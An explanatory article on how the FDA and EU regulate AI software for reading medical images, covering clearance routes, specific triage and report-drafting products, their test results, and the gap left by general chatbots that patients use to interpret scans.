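US law treats software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Regulators infer that intention from the maker's claims, the product's design and how the company sells it. A model that reads chest X-rays could be a research tool, an alert that moves urgent scans up a list or a diagnostic device, and each use requires different evidence.

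The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III, the riskiest, normally needs "approval", which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most imaging AI is in class II, which the FDA "clears" through the 510(k) procedure. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The maker does not usually have to show that the device improves patients' health.

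A new kind of device has no predicate, but if its risk is low or moderate, the maker can take the De Novo route and show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The FDA then creates a new category, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. Viz.ai took this route in 2018 with software that alerts specialists to suspected strokes on CT scans. The resulting category, for triage and notification software, now includes products from Aidoc and a2z Radiology AI.

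Breakthrough Device Designation moves a device up the FDA's review queue and gives its maker more feedback, according to Healthcare Dive's *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (2026). To qualify, a device must offer more effective diagnosis or treatment of a life-threatening or debilitating condition. Designation does not permit a company to sell the device, which must still pass an ordinary review. Only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorisation, according to a company announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), though the rest include devices still in development as well as those that failed.

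A predetermined change control plan lets a maker release planned updates to a device without a new FDA submission. The maker lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each new version must pass, and the FDA reviews this list along with the device. *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (Shrestha, 2025) describes a plan that lets a2z add training data, adjust how its software prepares images and accept a wider range of CT slice thicknesses, but not add findings.

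### A broad model with a short list of uses

Open-ended models fit this system badly because every route starts from a stated use. A claim such as "answers questions about medical images" would have no obvious predicate, and no test set could cover it. Companies usually respond by keeping the broad model and narrowing the claim. Shrestha calls this a "constrained shell" around a "generalist core" and recommends it to other developers. His firm, Innolitics, sells help with FDA submissions, so he has an interest in making the route look manageable.

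In November 2025, the FDA cleared a product from a2z that flags seven conditions on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Its scope is much narrower than the generalist medical AI proposed in a 2023 paper, which predicted that doctors would describe new tasks to a model in everyday words. a2z's co-founder Pranav Rajpurkar was a senior author of that paper. In Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*, he describes the company's aim as a generalist system that can expand across conditions. The FDA's summary does not use the term "foundation model", but Shrestha infers from the breadth of the training data that the product probably contains something like one.

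The company tested this product on 675 scans from 643 patients at 12 sites. Two US radiologists read each scan independently, and a third reading settled any disagreement. The software has several settings, and those that miss fewer cases give more false alarms. The table shows results at the balanced setting, except for hydronephrosis (a swollen kidney), where it shows the high-sensitivity setting.

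| Finding | Scans with the finding | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflamed gallbladder | 77 | 92.2 | 95.8 |
| Inflamed pancreas | 99 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Unruptured aortic aneurysm | 76 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| Acute diverticulitis | 76 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Hydronephrosis | 97 | 89.7 | 92.9 |
| Free air in the abdomen | 112 | 89.3 | 88.6 |
| Small bowel obstruction | 99 | 88.9 | 98.1 |

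To pass, the software needed an AUC above 0.95 for the first five findings, and a sensitivity and specificity above 80% for the last two. It met all of these thresholds. For small bowel obstruction, Innolitics gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of 81.2% to 93.7%, so even the lower end is above 80%.

These results are good, but the test had nearly one finding per scan (the seven counts add up to 636), unlike a normal day in an emergency department. If only 1% of patients had free air, a sensitivity of 89.3% and a specificity of 88.6% would produce about 13 false alerts for every correct one. False alerts also add up across findings. If the seven detectors made errors independently at the rates in the table, about 29% of scans with none of the conditions would trigger at least one alert. The true share could be lower, because errors overlap and healthy abdomens may be easier to read than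 those in the test.

Shrestha argues that triage software carries little risk because it changes when a radiologist opens a scan but not what the scan shows. The software leaves every scan in the ordinary queue and marks none as low priority. But moving one scan up the list pushes others back, and a false alert takes time to dismiss. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, warns in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort true detections from false ones.

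### Eleven findings judged equivalent to one

In January 2026, the FDA cleared an Aidoc triage product described in its summary as based on a foundation model (FDA, 2026). It flags 11 findings on CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis in adults, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction, injuries to the liver and spleen, and pelvic fracture. Its predicate was an earlier Aidoc product that flags only aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

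The FDA accepted the two products as substantially equivalent because both serve the same purpose, alerting specialists to scans that may be urgent. All 11 findings are time-sensitive, as a dissection is, and both products use modules that Aidoc fine-tuned from a locked foundation model, whose weights do not change in use. A product and its predicate can also cover different parts of the body. The predicate for a2z's abdominal software reads head CT scans.

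The intended-use statement limits what staff may do with the output. Each alert comes with a small, low-quality preview image captioned "Not for diagnostic use", and clinicians who receive an alert must open the full scan. Aidoc's foundation model may be able to detect many other conditions, but this clearance covers only the 11 listed.

Innolitics describes the supporting study as a retrospective test on 1,769 scans from six US sites, with 280 scans for each finding. Many scans therefore counted towards more than one finding. For pelvic fracture, Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* reports a sensitivity of 96.5% (92.0% to 98.9%) and a specificity of 96.4% (91.7% to 98.8%). Those intervals are consistent with about 140 scans with a fracture and 140 without. A hospital would need almost exactly the same number of fracture scans to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five points.

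The test scans differed from the training data "in time or center", so some could have come from a hospital that also supplied training scans. If so, the study would not fully count as external validation. The study also doesn't test few-shot learning, because Aidoc trained the software on images that people had labelled for each critical finding. Aidoc needed another submission to add findings. Within weeks of the clearance, it had a separate 510(k) before the FDA for four more, including pneumothorax on CT.

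### The clearances of September 2026

In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay as a computer-aided detection device. It goes further than triage software because it marks suspected abnormalities on the X-ray for the radiologist reading it. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) lists four categories: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the centre of the chest and the roots of the lungs, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs.

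The last category includes pneumothorax, so the product partly overlaps with the emergency department's tool. The category also includes fluid around the lung, which is often easier to see, so a department would want a separate performance figure for pneumothorax before relying on the product's marks.

In the same month, the FDA cleared a2z-Abdo-Triage, which already had a Breakthrough designation, for 10 further findings on abdominal and pelvic CT. These include appendicitis, abscesses, stones in the ureter, and injuries to the liver, kidney and spleen, according to Hall's *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (2026). Neither this article nor Hall's *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026) gives the number of patients in the tests or any accuracy figures. The results for a2z's first seven findings don't show how well it detects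 the 10 new ones, which are different conditions.

### Software that drafts the whole report

Aidoc's First Read and Harrison.ai's drafting software go beyond flagging a scan by writing a preliminary report, which a radiologist edits and signs. Both have a Breakthrough designation but remain investigational.

| Product | Status in December 2026 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| a2z-Unified-Triage | Cleared November 2025 | Flags 7 findings on abdominal and pelvic CT |
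| Aidoc CARE Multi-triage CT Body | Cleared January 2026 | Flags 11 findings on body CT |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Cleared September 2026 | Marks 4 categories of abnormality |
| a2z-Abdo-Triage | Cleared September 2026 | Flags 10 findings on abdominal and pelvic CT |
| Aidoc First Read | Designated June 2026, not cleared | Drafts reports covering more than 100 findings |
| Harrison.ai draft reporting | Designated November 2026, not cleared | Drafts reports from scans, earlier scans and patient history |

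Even the designation for First Read is narrower than the product. It covers four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays, according to a footnote in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), while Aidoc expects the software to report on more than 100. Aidoc has declined to make the full list public. The list is much longer but still fixed in advance, so users cannot ask First Read about other findings.

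Elad Walach, Aidoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that one model in the software detects diseases and later steps arrange the results into a report. He said validating the software across so many diseases is difficult, which was one reason to seek the designation and the closer contact with the FDA that it brings. He called automation the biggest risk and wants the software to require radiologists to take some action before accepting a draft.

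A triage alert can be tested against a reference reading without involving any doctors. A draft report changes the radiologist's starting point, so its maker also needs to compare radiologists who have the draft with radiologists who do not. Automation bias could make those with the draft worse at spotting whatever it omits. The maker may also struggle to find a predicate among products that only flag or mark findings, in which case De Novo would be the natural route.

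Harrison.ai reported that radiologists in a pilot reader study finished their reports 49% faster with a draft than without one (95% interval 43% to 54%). It also reported that, in an internal validation on 14 urgent findings, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

That is a useful safeguard if the radiologist trusts the draft on those six. The 63% does not measure how many findings the drafts invent or how many of the other 90 abnormalities they leave out. A radiologist who works twice as fast may be typing less, or may be spending less time looking at the scan. Harrison.ai's software also uses the patient's history and earlier reports, so a draft could mention a known nodule only because last year's report did. A fair test would therefore include a control without the current scan.

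### The study of more than 20,000 scans

The largest test of draft reports so far comes from Aidoc, which released preliminary results on 30 November 2026. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) says the study compared radiologists' reports written with and without First Read, covering more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Independent subspecialist radiologists rated each report without knowing whether First Read had been used. Their scale was adapted from RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's system for checking colleagues' readings.

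| Share of reports (%) | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT, reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0 | 94.5 |
| CT, clinically significant discrepancy | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Chest X-ray, reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2 | 93.9 |
| Chest X-ray, clinically significant discrepancy | 3.3 | 4.8 |

Aidoc presents these as relative reductions of 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays, or 20 fewer significant discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-rays. If the scans were split evenly among the four groups, either difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

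A more serious possibility is that the groups differed. Blinding stops reviewers from favouring one kind of report, but it does not make the two sets of scans or radiologists alike. If the radiologists who used First Read were more experienced, or had easier cases, their reports would have been better even without it. Random assignment would deal with this, and careful matching would too, though less reliably. The blinding may also be imperfect if drafts have a recognisable style.

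The study judged reports against reviewers' opinions, so a finding that both the report and the reviewer missed would count as agreement. The results are also averages, which could hide a few rare findings on which First Read makes radiologists worse. The discrepancy rate does not measure whether patients received treatment sooner. Aidoc developed the software and is seeking clearance for it, so it has a direct interest in the result. However, the study does test how well the radiologist and the software perform together, which is the right question for a drafting tool.

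### The FDA's position on generative AI and decision support

The FDA has no finished framework for generative AI devices. In June 2026, Healthcare Dive reported that the agency had held two advisory panels on the subject but had not finalised its early-2025 draft guidance on AI transparency, bias and monitoring. The August 2026 discussion paper sets no binding rules.

Companies can still get a generative product through the existing routes if they limit its use. On 25 June 2026, UpDoc received clearance for a system that uses large language models to contact patients between appointments. It can, for example, adjust the insulin dose of someone with type 2 diabetes, but only within limits set by a doctor. The model can converse freely, but its medical decisions stay within a testable range.

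In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, provided that it gives recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the basis for them. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. The FDA revised its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026, but it cannot remove the image restriction through guidance because the restriction is in the statute.

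A generalist model could be a medical device for some tasks and not for others, which its users might not expect. A company could offer, without FDA review, a model that suggests treatments from published guidelines, if doctors can check its sources. If the company offered the same model for finding a pneumothorax on an X-ray, it would be selling a device. Software that gives treatment recommendations directly to patients is not exempt either.

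### European rules

In the European Union, software with a medical purpose needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. As in the United States, the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising determine that purpose. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent certification body, called a notified body, has to assess it. A CE-marked version of DeepHealth's foundation model was in use in Europe before the FDA cleared the American product. The European version analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

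The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. It treats AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed setting the AI requirements for medical devices through device law rather than directly through the AI Act.

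### Chatbots with no medical purpose

A general chatbot that accepts X-rays generally falls outside medical device law in the US and Europe if its maker does not offer it for diagnosis. Walach told MedTech Dive that anyone can upload an X-ray to ChatGPT and get a report. According to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026), patients now open nearly half of all radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan has read them, and some ask AI models to help interpret their scans.

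The FDA's letter to Aidoc lists a company's obligations for a cleared device, including truthful labelling, controls on design and production, and reports to the agency when the device may have harmed a patient. The maker of a general chatbot has none of these medical-device obligations. It doesn't have to publish the chatbot's sensitivity for any finding or warn users when an update changes how the chatbot reads images. The EU's separate rules for general-purpose AI models require technical documentation, and more from the most powerful models, but they don't require a test of whether a model can read a scan.

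The FDA regulates products, not the practice of medicine, so doctors can use a chatbot on their own judgement. Hospitals can forbid this or set conditions, but no such check applies to patients who use one at home. Patients are also the least able to recognise invented findings, such as when frontier models have described X-rays that nobody attached.

Regulators could close part of the gap by treating image reading as a medical purpose whenever a company knows that many people use its chatbot that way. The company would then have safety duties, but it might respond by blocking medical images, and patients who can't easily reach a doctor would lose a source of help that may sometimes be right. The current rules cause a different problem, because a company that claims no medical use can let its chatbot process X-rays without the testing required of a company that openly claims one.

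### Should the review be lighter?

Companies argue that patients are already waiting too long. Aidoc cites a study by the Neiman Health Policy Institute, which found that the time to interpret outpatient scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. If drafts make radiologists faster and more accurate, slow regulatory review also delays diagnoses. Walach hopes to cover practically every disease on CT and X-ray within a year and a half, which would be hard if every few findings required a new submission.

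Harrison.ai also cites a safety record of more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries with no reported serious incidents. This offers some reassurance about gross failures but is weak evidence about missed findings, because if the software and the radiologist both overlook a small cancer, the radiologist doesn't know there is anything to report. The cancer may be discovered years later, and few people would trace it back to an omission in a draft report.

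Opponents of lighter review can also point out that the present review is already light. Aidoc and a2z got their triage products cleared with tests on stored scans, without a trial showing that patients were treated sooner. Dropping the review for findings added later would remove the main outside check on whether the software works for each of them. Specificity already varies among a2z's first seven findings. For example, it is 88.6% for free air and 98.1% for bowel obstruction.

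A company that skipped the FDA's review would often be relying on research that nobody had checked at another hospital. Phuntsho and colleagues found that only 97 of the 322 formally published studies comparing ways to adapt a foundation model (30.1%) included a qualifying test on outside patients.

As a compromise, the FDA could let change control plans cover new findings as well as improvements. A company with a cleared model could agree the pass mark, the number of positive cases and the mix of hospitals with the FDA in advance, then add each finding once the model passed the test for it. The company would still have to collect the cases, but it would avoid the wait for a separate submission. This would suit triage alerts better than draft reports, because draft reports also require testing how radiologists respond to the software.
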